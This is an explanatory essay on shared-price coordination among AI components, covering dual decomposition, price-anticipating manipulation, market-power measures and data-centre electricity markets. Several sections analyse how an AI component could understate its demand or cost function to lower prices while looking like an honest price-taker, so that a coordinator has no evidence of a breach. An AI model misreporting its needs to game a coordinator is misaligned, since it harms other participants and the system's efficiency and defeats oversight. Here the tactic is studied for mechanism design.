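# When AI components can move the shared prices that coordinate them

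## How a shared price coordinates separate components

Price-based coordination divides a scarce resource among decision-makers who choose for themselves. A coordinator, which may be a person or a program, broadcasts the price of one more unit. Each component (a semi-autonomous decision-maker, such as an AI agent or scheduling software) then chooses how much to demand at that price. The coordinator raises the price if total demand exceeds supply and lowers it if demand falls short. Economists have studied this procedure since the nineteenth century, and engineers use versions of it to allocate bandwidth and computing chips.

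A shared price is attractive because, under suitable conditions, it guarantees that components divide resources as a fully informed planner would, even though nothing in the system has all of that planner's information. One condition is that each component treats the price as unaffected by its own demand. An AI component that is large enough or informed enough may have no reason to do so.

### The allocation problem and its price

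Suppose that N components share c units of a resource. Component i receives z_i units and bears a private cost v_i(z_i), which might stand for delayed jobs or a slow video stream. More of the resource lowers the cost, and each further unit helps less than the one before. The problem is to

minimise v_1(z_1) + … + v_N(z_N), subject to z_1 + … + z_N = c.

A planner who knew every component's cost function could solve this allocation problem directly. Usually nobody knows them all, and the components cannot solve the problem separately, because any unit one component uses is unavailable to the others.

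The standard way round the difficulty is to stop enforcing the limit and charge for breaking it. The charge per unit is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and adding it to the total cost gives the Lagrangian:

L(z, λ) = Σ v_i(z_i) + λ(Σ z_i − c) = Σ [v_i(z_i) + λz_i] − λc.

The second form is the useful one. Hold λ fixed, and each square bracket contains the choice of a single component, so the joint problem falls apart into N private ones. Engineers call this dual decomposition. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013), in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws*, write it as two steps that alternate until the numbers stop changing:

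1. Each component chooses z_i to minimise v_i(z_i) + λz_i, its private cost plus its payment.
2. The coordinator sets λ_new = λ + γ(total demand − c).

Here λ is the shared price, the second step is the price update, and γ > 0 is the step size. Mathematicians call λ the dual variable, and economists call it the shadow price of the resource, because at the solution it measures how fast the total private cost would fall if capacity grew slightly.

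The update has an exact justification. Each price λ gives a value of L once the components have responded to it. Plotted against λ, these values form a hill that peaks where demand equals capacity, and the slope at any point is total demand minus c. *Distributed Large Scale Network Utility Maximization* (2009) states the same fact for networks, where the gap between capacity and demand is the gradient of the dual objective. The coordinator therefore needs only total demand minus c to climb the hill. If components may leave some capacity unused, the price must also be kept from dropping below zero.

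### Two components and one unit

Tanaka and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two components that share one unit. A component that receives z has a private cost of (z − 1)², so each has its lowest cost when it receives the whole unit.

At price λ, each component minimises (z − 1)² + λz. Setting the derivative to zero gives z = 1 − λ/2, so total demand is 2 − λ and the price update becomes λ_new = λ + γ(1 − λ). An honest run with a starting price of zero and γ = 1/2 goes as follows.

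| Round | Price λ | Demand of each | Total demand | Excess over capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The price settles at 1 and each component receives half a unit. Each bears a private cost of 1/4 and pays 1/2, for a total of 3/4.

Whether the price settles depends on the step size γ. In this example, each round multiplies the difference between λ and 1 by (1 − γ). With γ = 1, the price reaches 1 in one step. With γ = 2, it keeps jumping between 0 and 2, and with any larger step it moves further from 1 each round. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, proved more generally that in networks the procedure approaches the best allocation from any starting point, provided the step is small enough. Their limit on the step size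 is lower when components respond more sharply to price, when more of them share the busiest link, and when their routes cross more links. In the two-component example, the limit is exactly 2. They also proved convergence when links and users act on outdated figures, as long as the gaps between updates stay bounded.

Why is the final division efficient? Take the final price λ* and the final shares z_i*, and compare them with any other shares z_i′ that also add up to c. At price λ* each component preferred its own share, so

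v_i(z_i*) + λ*z_i* ≤ v_i(z_i′) + λ*z_i′.

Summing these inequalities over all components puts total payments of λ*c on each side, because both divisions use c units. The payments cancel, so the total private cost of the final division is no higher than that of any other. In the example that total is 1/2, compared with 5/8 for a split of 1/4 and 3/4. The total excludes payments because they only move money from the components to the coordinator.

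The coordinator needed only total demand, not any cost function, and the components needed only the price. *Network Utility Maximization Revisited* (2016) describes the same lack of shared information in communication networks. The operator does not know what rates are worth to users, and the users do not know one another's choices or the network's limits. Low and Lapsley call the price a coordination signal because it aligns what is best for each user with what is best for all of them together.

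### Prices and budget signals

A coordinator could also announce limits instead of a price. Such a broadcast limit or allotment is called a budget signal, and it may stay fixed or change with past use. In the example, a limit of half a unit each would have produced the same division immediately.

The success of equal limits depends on the two components being alike. Suppose the second component's cost is 3(z − 1)², so that the same shortage costs it three times as much. The same price update, with no change to the coordinator's program, settles at λ = 3/2, and the components take 1/4 and 3/4 of the unit. Total private cost is 3/4, compared with 1 under equal limits. The coordinator would have to know about the factor of three to set the right limits itself, but the price update finds them using only the components' demand.

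A limit holds from the first round, whereas components guided by a price may ask for twice what is available while the price is still moving, as the first row of the table shows. This matters where an overload does damage. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a design for mobile radio networks, relies on limits alone. Two autonomous agents propose changes to the quotas for different kinds of traffic and to an overall cap. An arbiter admits a proposal only if the quotas still fit under the cap and delay-sensitive traffic keeps a guaranteed minimum. It also rejects changes that are very small or that touch a quota too soon after its last change.

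Many systems mix the two signals by giving each component a budget of artificial money and letting a price ration the resource. The budget limits spending, while the quantity it buys depends on the price. In the basic scheme, a component weighs its payment against its private cost. Credits that buy nothing outside the system have no outside value to weigh, so a component has good reason to spend them all eventually. The guarantee one can hope for therefore changes to Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other allocation would help one component without hurting another.

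### Where AI agents meet such signals

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example of the mixed kind, the market Google uses to allocate several hundred thousand AI-training chips among its engineering teams. Each team receives an income of credits, set by a top-down planning process outside the market (*Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart*, 2026). An automated bidder uses the team's job queue and credit balance to set a bid b for each chip type. At a price p, the team gets b/p chips, or the number it asked for if that is smaller. About once a minute, the system finds the price at which demand fits supply. Because it already has all the bids, it can search for that price directly instead of repeatedly announcing prices and waiting for responses.

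Average occupancy of one popular chip type was 93% in the market, against 75% in a comparable pool with fixed allotments. These were working pools, not a controlled trial, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work each one attracts. Software already does the bidding in the market, under settings that people may adjust but mostly leave alone, and an AI agent could take over the bidding without any change to the market.

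Language models already influence the prices used to allocate network capacity. *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (Prediger, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network shared by three public-safety services. An operator reports an event, such as a fire, in ordinary language. A language model converts the report into a priority from 1 to 10 for each service affected, and the priority sets that service's budget, its income and how aggressively its agent bids. The agents are deterministic and simpler than the language model, and their bids set the price. Every 30 seconds they bid for processor time and bandwidth, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

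In household electricity, by contrast, the model responds to a price that somebody else sets. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, had language models schedule a car charger, a washing machine and a dishwasher against a British tariff with a new price every half hour. Over seven days, the agents achieved 96.7% to 98.0% of the savings that the mathematically best schedule would make over a simple off-peak timer. In an earlier design, *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), the model also makes the scheduling decisions itself instead of passing them to a conventional optimiser. In these experiments, the agent looks up the tariff as a list of 48 numbers, which one household's actions do not change.

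Agents may also come to depend on prices for coordination because nobody has the authority to assign resources. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) considers such a case, in which AI agents buy and sell computing services across separate domains.

### From Walras to network pricing

The French economist Léon Walras proposed the price update in 1874 and called it tâtonnement, or groping. Prices move in proportion to excess demand until supply and demand meet. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2023) recounts the research on whether this process converges. Walras conjectured that it would but had no conclusive evidence. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that market-clearing prices exist under general conditions, which left open whether tâtonnement would reach them. Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz then showed that the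 process converges when goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in one good's price increases the excess demand for every other good. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed an economy of three goods and three consumers in which the prices never settle.

Economists lost much of their interest in the subject after Scarf's example, but the example does not apply to the allocation problem above. In Scarf's economy, a change in prices also changes what each consumer can afford, and demand can then respond in ways that keep prices from settling. In dual decomposition, a payment is just another cost, and the coordinator always has a single concave function to maximize.

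Network engineers took up the idea in the 1990s to share the internet's links among millions of computers without a central controller. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that simple rules for speeding up and slowing down could bring a network to an optimum, with shadow prices as one form of feedback. The paper lists "tatonnement" among its keywords. In Frank Kelly's version, each user names a payment and the network divides capacity in proportion to the payments. In Low and Lapsley's version, a year later, users choose their rates and pay what the network charges, as in the two-component example. Computer scientists have since returned to tâtonnement itself, and Goktas and colleagues mention load balancing and the pricing of cryptocurrency transactions among its applications.

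### Where the guarantee needs price-taking

Walras assumed perfect competition, in which no producer or consumer can influence the prices that emerge. The engineering versions inherited this assumption. Kelly's *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* states that the user "does not anticipate the impact of its own choice" on the system, and adds in a footnote that this is reasonable when there are many users. Sivan and colleagues assume a "large market" in their proof that Google's market is efficient. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) points out a related gap in the standard methods that use shadow prices to allocate resources such as GPUs over time. Those methods assume the planner knows the resource's true value to each agent, so they do not account for agents that misreport it.

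Dual decomposition assumes that a component's choice does not affect the price. In step 1, each component minimises v_i(z_i) + λz_i with λ held constant, and the proof of efficiency compares its chosen share with every alternative at the same price λ*. That comparison is accurate enough for one household among millions, but it is wrong for the two components in the example because each accounts for half of all demand. If one of them asks for less, the price falls below 1 on every unit it still buys, and Tanaka and colleagues show that it can end up paying less in total than the 3/4 it would pay if it acted honestly.

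## What price-taking assumes, and what a component gains by dropping it

Price-taking means choosing demand as if one's own choice had no effect on the price, whether or not it does. Writers often confuse ignoring this effect with not having one. In *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control*, Ygge and Akkermans (2011) compared markets with conventional controllers as ways of distributing cold air among the offices of a large building. They define a competitive agent as one that treats prices as exogenous, and then explain this to mean that its impact on prices is negligible. Wellman is more careful in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, where competitive agents ignore their own influence on prices, even though it may be large.

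### Being unable to move a price, and not trying to

Some components, such as a single household on a national electricity grid, are too small to move the price and lose nothing by ignoring their effect on it.

A larger component may move the price without taking that effect into account. Both components in the two-component example do this when they follow the prescribed steps, and each still changes what the other pays. In the variant where a shortage costs one of them three times as much, its honest demand pushes up the price and raises the other component's total cost, payment included, from 3/4 to 15/16. Both components are still following the prescribed steps, and the price is higher because one needs the resource more.

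Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, describe a worker in the same position, who supplies a lot of labour at the going wage. The worker has monopoly power, because working less would raise the wage, but does not use it. Makowski and Ostroy reserve the term "perfect competition" for markets where rivalry leaves nobody able to move the price. Two people who trade taking prices as given may behave like perfect competitors, but either could shift those prices by misstating what they want.

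A component starts manipulating the price when its demand affects the price and it takes that effect into account in deciding how much to demand. Such a component is called price-anticipating. A component that has been ignoring its influence can start using it without growing, since an update that lets its scheduling software predict the price is enough. The coordinator may get no warning of the change.

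### When each kind of buyer stops

The marginal benefit of the resource is −v′(z), the rate at which a component's private cost falls as it receives more. A price-taker minimises v(z) + λz with λ held fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−v′(z) = λ.

The component keeps buying until a little more of the resource is worth exactly its price.

A price-anticipating component treats the final price as a function of its own demand, λ(z). It minimises v(z) + λ(z)z, and the product rule gives

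−v′(z) = λ(z) + zλ′(z).

Here λ′(z) is the component's price impact. The extra term appears because buying one more unit raises the price of all the units the component was already buying. If a team is buying 100 chips at 10 credits each, and one more chip would push the price to 10.05, the team would pay 10.05 credits for that chip and 5 more in total for the first hundred. It should buy the extra chip only if that chip is worth at least 15.05 credits to it.

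The term zλ′(z) also distinguishes a small component from a passive one. It is close to zero for a small component, so the two conditions nearly agree. A passive component leaves the term out of its calculation even though the term is substantial. Because the term multiplies the quantity bought by the price's sensitivity to that quantity, a component that buys almost nothing has little to gain from moving the price, even if it could move it a long way.

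### One strategic component in the example

Suppose that component 2 still takes the price as given and demands 1 − λ/2. The price settles when the two demands add up to one unit:

z_1 + 1 − λ/2 = 1, so λ = 2z_1.

Component 1 therefore determines the final price through its own demand, with a price impact of 2. Its total cost is

(z_1 − 1)² + 2z_1 · z_1 = 3z_1² − 2z_1 + 1,

which is lowest at z_1 = 1/3. Its marginal benefit there is 4/3, equal to the price of 2/3 plus 1/3 × 2, as the condition for a price-anticipating buyer requires.

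| | Both take the price as given | Component 1 anticipates the price |
|---|---|---|
| Price λ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shares of components 1 and 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Component 1: private cost + payment | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 | 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 |
| Component 2: private cost + payment | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 | 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9 |
| Coordinator's receipts | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total private cost, without payments | 1/2 | 5/9 |

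Tanaka and colleagues get the same division by having component 1 bid 1/3 in every round, whatever the price. Component 1 gives up a third of its share, which raises its private cost by 7/36, but its payment falls by 10/36.

Any demand between 1/6 and 1/2 leaves component 1 better off than its honest demand, so it does not have to hit 1/3 exactly and needs only a rough idea of how component 2 responds. The incentive to understate demand is strongest for small cuts, where the damage is hardest to notice. If component 1 cuts its honest demand by ε, its own total falls by ε − 3ε², while the combined private cost of the two components rises by only 2ε². A cut of 0.05 lowers component 1's total by about 0.043 and raises the combined private cost by 0.005.

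### Who pays for the gain

The coordinator loses 1/3, or 12/36, in receipts. Component 1, the manipulator, gains 3/36. Component 2, the bystander, gains 7/36 because it gets a larger share at a lower price without giving anything up. A coordinator that relies on complaints from other components to detect manipulation would therefore receive none in this case.

The remaining 2/36, or 1/18, is the rise in total private cost from 1/2 to 5/9. It is the real loss, because nobody receives it. Lower receipts may matter if they were meant to pay for new capacity, but the components still have that money, and the coordinator could recover it with a fixed fee. The fee would not correct the division of the resource. In the manipulated division, component 2 has twice as much as component 1, even though extra resource is worth only 2/3 per unit to component 2 and 4/3 to component 1. Moving a sixth of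 the unit from component 2 to component 1 would close that gap. The gap averages 1/3 over the move, so the loss is 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18.

An increase of one ninth in total private cost is mild compared with the loss in some other markets. *Double-Auction Mechanisms for Resource Trading Markets* (2019) analyses a market in which users bid for network capacity and a supplier bids to provide it. When the supplier and the users all anticipate how their bids affect prices, the efficiency loss is 100%.

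A large component that reports its demand honestly pays more than the cost it imposes on others, because a single price charges every unit at the value of the last one. If component 1 were absent, component 2 would take the whole unit and bear no private cost. By taking half, component 1 imposes a private cost of 1/4 on component 2, but it pays 1/2. Makowski and Ostroy describe the corresponding problem for a seller, a large worker who is paid for every hour only what the last hour adds and so earns less in total than the labour contributes. A very small buyer has almost no such mismatch, since all of its purchases are close to the margin.

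### A claim, an approximation or an instruction

Economists usually present price-taking as a claim about behaviour, but the formal theory does not explain it. Makowski and Ostroy point out that theorists asked to justify it appeal to conditions outside the theory, most often the large number of buyers and sellers. In engineering, *Market Mechanisms with Non-Price-Taking Agents* (2011) cites sixteen works on price-based allocation and finds that all of them assume price-taking.

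Price-taking has better support as an approximation. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, showed that reporting demand honestly is generally not a consumer's best reply, but that under certain conditions the gain from misreporting shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Ygge and Akkermans consider the assumption very reasonable in markets of at least moderate size, or where agents are unsure how others will behave. However, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, consider a game in which each agent submits a demand function, and the Nash equilibrium can be far from the efficient outcome even though an agent in a large economy usually gains little by misstating its demand.

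A designer who writes the components' code can program them to take prices as given. Wellman notes that designers can build competitive behaviour into software agents even when the agents are not small. Ygge and Akkermans treat economic theory as a blueprint for agents, so it hardly matters whether people behave as the theory assumes. But they also discuss an earlier auction algorithm in which every bidder follows a fixed formula, and remark that it is unclear why any agent would do so unless someone could impose the formula from outside.

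The idea of imposing price-taking is older than software. In the 1930s and 1940s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed that a socialist planning board should raise and lower prices in response to excess demand, while plant managers adjusted production to those prices. Lange saw that the managers of large state enterprises could influence prices, so price-taking had to be "imposed on them by the Central Planning Board as an accounting rule" (quoted in Makowski and Ostroy). The proof of efficiency supports Lange, since it requires only that everyone follow the rule, however large they are, but it gives them no reason to do so.

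Leonid Hurwicz, whose first work in this field grew out of the Lange–Lerner debate, studied that missing reason. In the systems he analysed, each participant initially has information only about itself. This makes price-taking hard to enforce, because the coordinator cannot check a participant's demand without knowing that participant's cost function.

*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) summarises the resulting theory. In 1972 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully, whatever the others do. He then proved that, in a standard exchange economy, no such mechanism can guarantee both that outcomes are Pareto-efficient and that nobody is worse off for taking part. The theorem concerns economies whose participants trade with one another, and a coordinator that can keep or add money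 is less constrained.

In the two-component example, component 1 can manipulate the price without giving a coordinator that sees only demands any evidence of a breach. It acts as a price-taker whose private cost is (z − 1)²/2, half the true figure. It then demands 1 − λ in every round, the price settles at 2/3, and component 1 receives 1/3, which is the best manipulation found above. A constant bid of 1/3 would look suspicious because it never responds to the price, but these demands respond just as those of an honest component with a smaller need would.

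In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished legal from illegal strategies. The rules define the legal ones, but the "true game" also includes everything else participants are able to do. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. Hurwicz observed that some rules need no human guard, such as those enforced by car park devices that slash the tyres of drivers who use an unauthorised exit. The nearest software equivalent would be a routine that turns prices into demands and that the component cannot alter. The routine would still need the component's cost function as an input, and the component could understate it.

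### Components with no stake in the payment

An AI component has no use for money of its own. If that makes it indifferent to payments, it has no motive to manipulate a price, but it also has no reason to respond to one. Suppose component 1 minimises (z − 1)² alone. It then demands the whole unit at every price, so the price climbs to 2, where component 2 demands nothing. Total private cost is then 1, nearly twice the 5/9 that manipulation produced, even though component 1 has not exploited its influence on the price. Makowski and Ostroy quote Milton Friedman's version of this objection to market socialism: people whose rewards do not depend on what they do have no reason to act on the information in prices.

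Designers therefore have to include payments in a component's objective, and how they do so affects its motive to influence the price. An instruction to find the demand that minimises v(z) + λz at the announced λ specifies a procedure, and a component that follows it is price-taking, however large it is. If the instruction is instead to achieve the lowest possible total of private cost and payments, it specifies a result. In the two-component example the right answer is then 1/3, and a component that finds it is doing what its designer asked.

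A component's incentive to move the price also depends on where the payments go. If the coordinator refunds them in equal shares, each component in the honest outcome gets back exactly what it paid, and component 1's best demand returns to 1/2. A component gains from a lower price only if it pays in more than it gets back, and if it pays in less, it gains from a higher price.

Components' incentives change again when they buy with budgets of artificial credits. If there is only one resource and credits are worthless after the sale, each component spends all its credits and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the credits. Spending less would only shrink that share, so a component can't gain by manipulating the price.

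With just two resources, the motive to misreport returns. *Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which two buyers have 10 credits each, and one unit of each of two goods is for sale. Buyer 1 values a unit of the first good at 10 and a unit of the second at 3, while buyer 2's values are the reverse. Credits have no value except to buy these goods. When both buyers report honestly, each good costs 10 credits, and each buyer gets the good it values more, for a payoff of 10.

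Now buyer 1 pretends its values are 5 and 15. The prices become 5 and 15, and buyer 2 still spends everything on the second good, which is now more expensive. Buyer 1 gets all of the first good for 5 credits and spends the other 5 on a third of the second good. Its true payoff rises to 11, and buyer 2's falls to 20/3.

Here the coordinator collects 20 credits either way, and the other buyer bears the loss. The payoffs total 17⅔ instead of 20, but the division is still Pareto efficient because no trade could help one buyer without hurting the other. Buyer 1's false statement of preferences had the same effect as a much larger budget, since honest buyers would have reached this division if buyer 1 had started with about 17 of the 20 credits and buyer 2 with about 3. A component whose only goal is to finish its own jobs can therefore have a reason to manipulate prices when it spends one budget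 on several resources, as teams do in Google's market for different types of chip. How much it could gain depends on how far its bids move the prices.

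## Measuring a component's influence on the price

Economists built most measures of market power for sellers, because regulators have worried more about monopolies than about large buyers. Each measure has a counterpart for a component that buys from a shared pool. The most exact counterpart depends on the component's private cost function, which the coordinator usually cannot see. The cruder ones can be calculated from quantities alone.

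### The Lerner index and its version for buyers

In 1934 Abba Lerner, whose price-taking rule for socialist managers came up earlier, proposed measuring a seller's market power by the share of the price that exceeds marginal cost:

L = (P − MC)/P.

A seller with no influence on the price expands production until its marginal cost equals the price, so its index, L, is zero. For a seller that maximises its profit, L = 1/e, where e is the percentage of its sales it would lose by raising the price 1%. If it would lose 5%, L is 0.2, and a unit with a marginal cost of 40 sells for 50.

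A buyer with market power pays less for the last unit than that unit is worth to it. Rearranging the price-anticipating buyer's condition gives

(marginal value − λ)/λ = zλ′(z)/λ = 1/ε.

Marginal value is −v′(z). The elasticity of residual supply, ε, is the percentage by which the amount left for this component grows when the price rises 1%.

In the two-component example, component 2 takes 1 − λ/2 and leaves λ/2, which is proportional to the price. So ε is 1 at every price, and the ratio should also be 1. When component 1 manipulates the price optimally, its marginal value is 4/3 and the price is 2/3, which gives a ratio of (4/3 − 2/3)/(2/3) = 1. The buyer's ratio has no upper limit, unlike Lerner's index for sellers, which cannot exceed 1. With ε = 1/2, for example, a buyer would stop buying when the last unit was worth three times its price.

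The left side of the equation describes what a component did, and the right side describes what it was able to do. If component 1 follows the prescribed steps, its marginal value and the price are both 1, so its ratio is zero even though ε is still 1. A nonzero ratio would prove manipulation to a coordinator that could observe it. But a component that understates its cost to look like a price-taker also has an apparent ratio of zero.

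A coordinator has a better chance of estimating ε, because the estimate requires only the other components' demand at nearby prices. In Google's chip market, where a team bidding b gets b/p chips, a team with a share s of the chips has 1/ε = s/(1 − s), as long as no other team has reached the number of chips it asked for. If a team cuts its purchases by 1%, the price falls by about 0.11% if the team has a tenth of the chips and by 1% if it has half.

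More generally, suppose that total supply rises by ε_S per cent, and the other components' demand falls by η per cent, when the price rises 1%. A component with share s then faces

ε = [ε_S + (1 − s)η]/s.

A large share makes ε small and influence large, but only for given values of ε_S and η.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares and does not include the elasticities. For four buyers with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. It would be 1 for a single buyer and 0.001 for a thousand equal buyers. Regulators often write the shares as percentages, which turns 0.30 into 3,000.

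The formula for ε shows when this number is informative. If each buyer expects the others to keep their quantities fixed, η is zero and each buyer's ratio is s/ε_S. The share-weighted average of these ratios is HHI/ε_S. If ε_S were 3, the four buyers above would hold the price below marginal value by an average of about 10% of the price. If ε_S were 0.3, the same shares would give an average gap of 100% of the price.

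The HHI also does not show which component is using market power. In the two-component example, it rises from 1/2 to 5/9 when component 1 manipulates the price, because component 1's share shrinks and the bystander's grows. A coordinator that investigated the largest buyer would therefore investigate the bystander.

With AI agents, it is also harder to decide what counts as one buyer. A hundred agents with a 1% share each give an HHI of 0.01. If 60 of them run the same bidding software and cut their demand together, it makes more sense to count them as one buyer, which raises the HHI to 0.364. Similarly, *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that errors by AI shoppers leave market prices undistorted if each consumer has little price impact and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Agents with a shared bias violate the condition on errors, even when each agent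 is tiny.

### Pivotal suppliers and pivotal buyers

Electricity regulators prefer tests that compare supply with demand hour by hour, because storage is limited and customers barely respond to prices at short notice. A supplier is pivotal if the rest of the market cannot meet demand without it. The residual supply index is the other suppliers' total capacity divided by demand, so a supplier is pivotal when its index is below 1.

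| Supplier | Capacity (MW) | Others' capacity (MW) | Index when demand is 65 MW | Index when demand is 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 1.38 | 0.90 |

No supplier is pivotal when demand is 65 MW, but all three are at 100 MW, including the smallest, even though their capacities and the HHI of those capacities (0.35) are unchanged. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale power markets in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, uses a stricter version of the test that removes a supplier together with its two largest rivals. All three suppliers in the table would fail it at either level of demand.

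A buyer's influence on the price depends on whether the resource would still be scarce without it. For example, three teams might want 55, 40 and 15 chips at a price of zero when only 100 are available. Without the smallest team, demand would be 95, so its index is 0.95. That team accounts for only 14% of demand, but it could bring the price to zero by asking for 5 chips instead of 15. In the two-component example, component 1's index is exactly 1 because component 2 alone would use the whole unit. Component 1 can therefore bring the price to zero only by taking nothing.

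### Where market share misleads

A buyer with 40% of a market in which ε_S is 8 and η is 0.5 has an ε of about 21, so the ratio is only 5% even if the buyer fully exploits its position. A buyer with 4% of a market where supply is fixed and η is 0.1 has an ε of 2.4 and could reach a ratio of 42%.

Local limits often produce the second situation. Suppose a town uses 110 MW and the only power line into it carries 100 MW, so the last 10 MW must come from expensive local generators. A data centre that uses 20 MW of the town's total might be only 0.2% of regional demand, but without it the town would need 90 MW, which the line could carry, and the local price would fall to the regional one. Price differences of this kind can be large. In PJM's auction of generating capacity for 2025/2026, the price was $269.92 per megawatt-day across the region and $466.35 in the zone served by Baltimore Gas and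 Electric, according to Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*.

A very large buyer can also have no influence on prices. Brenner, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency*, modelled a company that runs data centres in several places and can move computing work between them, with its total demand fixed. They proved that moving the work changes no price as long as the same power lines are full and the same generators set the prices. Any saving on the company's bill then equals the saving in generating costs, however big the company is. The company can influence prices only when a shift changes which lines are full or which generators are at their limits.

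Their three-zone example covers both cases. If the company can move a quarter of its load, it makes the same choice as a planner who minimises generating cost. If it can move half, its choice differs from the planner's, as these figures in dollars per megawatt-hour show.

| | No shifting | Planner's choice | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating cost of the whole system | 47.20 | 44.90 | 48.83 |
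| Company's bill | 17.60 | 15.32 | 15.25 |

The company moves work into the two expensive zones so that a generator in the cheap zone no longer sets the price there. That price then drops from $40 to zero. Compared with the planner's choice, this saves the company 7 cents but adds $3.93 to the system's costs. *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting* (Brenner, Roald and Amin, 2025) found the same manoeuvre in an earlier two-zone model.

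In a simulated year on a synthetic 73-node grid, a company that used about 20% of all the electricity occasionally raised generating costs by shifting its load. When it could move a quarter of its load, costs were higher than they would have been without any shifting in 4.6% of hours. When it could move half, that share rose to 10.7%. The company was the same size in both runs, so the increase came from its greater flexibility.

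Over the year, most of what the company gained by anticipating prices came at the expense of generators. With half its load movable, it saved $30.6 million, compared with $23.1 million under the planner's choices, while generating costs fell by $4.2 million instead of $4.7 million. Like component 2, other customers benefited from somebody else's manipulation, saving 2.5% on their bills compared with 0.4% under the planner.

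### Ability and incentive

Residual supply determines whether a component can move the price. Whether it wants to depends on how much it still has to buy at that price. Suppose it has already bought k units at a fixed price. A change in λ then affects only the remaining z − k, and the buyer's ratio becomes

(marginal value − λ)/λ = (1/ε) × (z − k)/z.

In the two-component example, component 1's best share is (1 + k)/3.

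| Bought in advance, k | Component 1's best share | Price λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 5/12 | 5/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 7/12 | 7/6 |

The elasticity is 1 in every row, so component 1's ability to move the price never changes. With half a unit bought in advance, it has nothing left to buy and chooses the efficient share. With three quarters, it resells part of its holding, so it benefits from a high price. The protection lasts as long as the contract. If the next contract's price is based on recent market prices, the component can gain by pushing them down again before it renews.

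*Market Efficiency and Capacity Investment under Flexible Price-Making Loads* (Brenner, Deka and Amin, 2026) shows this incentive in a buyer with no such contracts. Its simulated data-centre operator uses 750 MW, about 15% of the system's energy, and can move a quarter of that to other hours. On one day, a planner would add 187.5 MW to the operator's load in the morning, when power is cheap. The operator adds only about 92 MW, because the full shift would exhaust the cheapest available generator and raise the morning price from $24.50 to $25.04 per megawatt-hour. The increase would apply to all 937.5 MW of its morning load and cost it about $500 an hour. The smaller shift cuts the operator's bill by $880 compared with the planner's shift, but the system loses $1,180 of a possible $6,050 saving.

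Over the simulated year, the operator delivered 75% of the savings available from moving load between hours and 93% of those available from moving it between places. The share for moving load between hours varied widely by month. It was 96% in August and 44% in April, although the operator and the amount of movable load were the same. In summer, demand is high enough that the next generator usually costs at most about $1 more per megawatt-hour than the last, so holding back gains little. In spring and autumn, the cheap hours sometimes fall next to a jump in generator cost of about $15 per megawatt-hour.

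The unrealised savings from moving load between hours come to about $0.7 million a year, on a system that costs roughly $0.6 billion to run. Both simulations have a single strategic buyer that predicts prices perfectly, which gives it influence separate from its size. They show what a data-centre operator would gain by anticipating prices, but not whether any real operator does so.

### Data centres and the price of capacity

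PJM's capacity auctions are the best-documented case of AI-related demand moving the price of a scarce resource. In these auctions, PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, and it uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. The same price applies to all the capacity bought, regardless of whose demand made it necessary.

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company, watches these markets for market power and manipulation. According to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres accounted for $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the auction for 2028/2029, and for $29.4 billion (46.2%) over the last four auctions. In the first half of 2026, these capacity costs made up $11.11 of the $114.50 total cost of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power.

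The forecast for 2028/2029 included 21,470 MW of data-centre demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives PJM's forecast of total peak demand as 156,000 MW for 2026 and 183,000 MW for 2030. Data centres therefore make up about an eighth of peak demand, but they account for well over a third of the charges. According to the report, supply responds so little because obstacles outside the market keep new power plants from coming online fast enough.

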